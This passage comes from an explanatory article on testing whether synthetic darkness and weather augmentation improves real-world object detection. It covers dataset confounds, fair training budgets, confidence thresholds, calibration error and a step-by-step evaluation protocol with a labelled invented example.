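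The difference may arise because simulated rain resembles the noise and blur used in training, or because the detector had more room to improve in the rain. Either way, an average over all test conditions would hide how little the detector improved on clear nights. Papers should always report results for synthetic and real test images separately.

### Different classes, scenes and object sizes

When clean and dark images come from different datasets, the difference in a detector's scores reflects the content of the images as well as the lighting. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors under distribution shift, lists changes in class frequency, object size, scene layout and annotation rules alongside changes in appearance. These changes often occur together.

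Object size can affect detection accuracy more than light level does. In the AODRaw test by Pais and colleagues, mAP was 11 for the smallest people and 57 for the largest, but varied between 28 and 35 across the light levels. If the people in the darkest images stood closer to the camera and so appeared larger, this could have hidden a substantial loss from darkness.

The number of test images can also affect results. Michaelis and colleagues used 725 images in each of their clear, rainy and snowy test sets, because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. They did not test on real fog, because BDD100K's validation set has only 13 foggy images.

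Researchers can remove part of the problem by scoring only the classes that both datasets share, reporting results by object size, and drawing test sets of equal size. To find out what went wrong in the remaining cases, Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring each stage of the detector separately:

- the share of real objects for which the detector proposes at least one suitable box
- how often it names the class correctly when given the true box
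- how far its boxes are from the true ones when it does find an object
- whether its confidence matches how often it is right

If darkness reduces the share of objects with a suitable proposal, for example, retraining the part that assigns classes can't recover the missing ones.

### Unequal training

Adding altered copies of images often means more training, as may have happened in the 2023 experiment with darkened images. Michaelis and colleagues don't mention changing the number of passes when they added painted copies. Twelve passes through COCO's 118,000 training images in batches of 8 take 177,000 weight updates. With the same number of passes, doubling the images doubles the updates to 354,000.

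Danish and colleagues trained every model for 18,000 updates, which makes the comparison fairer. But the augmented models still processed more images than the baseline, because they received both the original and the altered version of each image at every update. A fully fair baseline would receive two clean versions of each image, such as two different crops.

Comparing scores on clean images partly checks whether augmentation helps with a specific condition or improves the detector overall. In the same study, a second detector, FCOS, gained 5.9 points on clear nights from the augmentation, far more than Faster R-CNN gained, but it also gained 7.5 points on sunny daytime images. The augmentation evidently made FCOS better overall, and there is no sign that it helped specifically with darkness.

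### Confidence thresholds

AP summarises a detector's performance over all confidence levels, but a car or robot has to use a single confidence threshold and discard every detection below it. Choosing that threshold means trading missed objects against false alarms.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured what happens when engineers choose that threshold in good conditions. They took a YOLOv8x detector and used conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping the average share of missed objects below a limit $\alpha$. From $n$ annotated images, it picks the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

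$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed at that threshold. With 99 images and a limit of 20 percent, the detector may miss at most 19.2 percent of the objects in those images. The small margin allows for chance. The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same conditions.

When the confidence threshold was set on clear daytime BDD100K images to miss at most 20 percent of objects, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Setting a separate threshold for each night condition brought the misses back under the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could meet a much lower limit, because the detector did not find 11 to 18 percent of the objects at any confidence. A study that reported only AP would not show any of these problems.

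Fixed confidence thresholds can also distort AP. Pais and colleagues used a threshold of 0.50, so some of the collapse in AP on their darkest images may come from lower confidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of 3D detectors under synthetic perturbations, avoids relying on a single threshold by evaluating confidence at twelve, from 0.05 to 0.60, and reporting the mean.

### Calibration under shift

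A detector is well calibrated if, among detections with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 percent are correct. The usual measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), sorts detections into groups with similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a group has 100 detections with an average confidence of 0.8 and 55 are correct, the group's error is 25 percentage points.

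Training with synthetic augmentation can raise accuracy but make calibration worse. The table shows Danish and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN. In the last row, training also penalised the detector for predicting different classes or boxes for the original and altered versions of an image.

| Training | AP50, sunny day | AP50, clear night | D-ECE, clear night (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 51.8 | 38.9 | 27.9 |
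| With altered copies | 50.6 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| With altered copies and consistent predictions | 52.8 | 42.5 | 15.8 |

Altered copies alone raised night accuracy slightly but increased the calibration error by one point. Requiring consistent predictions almost halved the error and added 3.1 points of AP50. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports a calibration error of 8.5 percent on BDD100K for a different design, but gives no separate figure for night images.

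A model that is well calibrated on synthetic images may be poorly calibrated on real ones. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026), a network trained on rendered images estimates the orientation of a satellite. Dolgov calculated error margins that should contain the true orientation 90 percent of the time, and on new synthetic images they did. On real photographs of a satellite model, they contained it only 21 to 38 percent of the time under soft light and 9 to 15 percent under a harsh lamp. A detector whose confidence was tuned on artificially darkened images could fail in the same way, although this task is not object detection.

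Confidence can also be too low. Taylor and colleagues fitted a model on BDD100K to predict whether each box marks a real object. In real fog, 17 percent of the boxes given a probability of about 9 percent were correct. Recalibrating on annotated images from the new conditions can fix the probabilities, but it won't make the detector find objects it has missed.

### A protocol for a convincing transfer test

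The following test would avoid most of these problems. It applies to darkness, overexposure or blur, provided that suitable real photographs exist.

1. **Write down the prediction first.** State which score should rise, by how much, and what result would count as failure. Dolgov did this for every experiment added after peer review, and five of the rules he had set led him to soften or qualify an earlier claim.
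2. **Collect matched real images.** Photograph the same scenes in good and bad conditions, at several sites and with at least two cameras. Draw the boxes on the good images where nothing has moved, and have two people annotate a sample of the rest.
3. **Measure the conditions.** Record electrons per pixel or blur length for the real images. Report PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for the synthetic ones, and include the strengths that the real images contain.
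4. **Train fair pairs.** Start each pair of detectors from the same weights and give both the same number of updates and images. One receives clean images and the other a mixture of clean and altered ones. Use at least two detector designs and three random seeds for each.
5. **Keep the real test images out of every choice.** Choose the augmentation strength, the stopping point and the confidence threshold on other images.
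6. **Test in four settings:** clean images, the synthetic perturbation used in training, a different synthetic version of it, and real perturbed images.
7. **Report scores that matter in use.** Give COCO AP and AP50 for each setting, broken down by object size, along with missed objects and false alarms at a threshold fixed on clean images, and the calibration error.
8. **Estimate the uncertainty by scene.** Resample whole drives or sites, not single video frames.

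The sample has to be large enough to detect the effect. Pais and colleagues drew samples of 500 people, and the real-image score varied by about 2 points between them. This variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 1 point would take four times as many people, or about 2,000. Testing both detectors on the same images also helps, because a hard scene then lowers both scores rather than just one.

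An invented example shows how to read the results, with all scores in COCO AP:

| Detector | Clean | Synthetic darkness | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 49.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Trained further on clean images | 50.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Trained further on clean and darkened images | 49.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 |

In real darkness, the detector trained on darkened images scores 7 points higher than the original detector and 4 points higher than the detector trained further on clean images, which is the fair comparison. On synthetic darkness, its gain over the detector trained further on clean images is 8 points, so half of the gain transferred to real darkness. The gap between clean and real dark scores fell from 20.0 to 15.5 points, a reduction of 22.5 percent, and the clean score dropped by only half a point. If the 4-point gain held across seeds, sites and both detector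 designs, it would be good evidence that the synthetic darkness helped.
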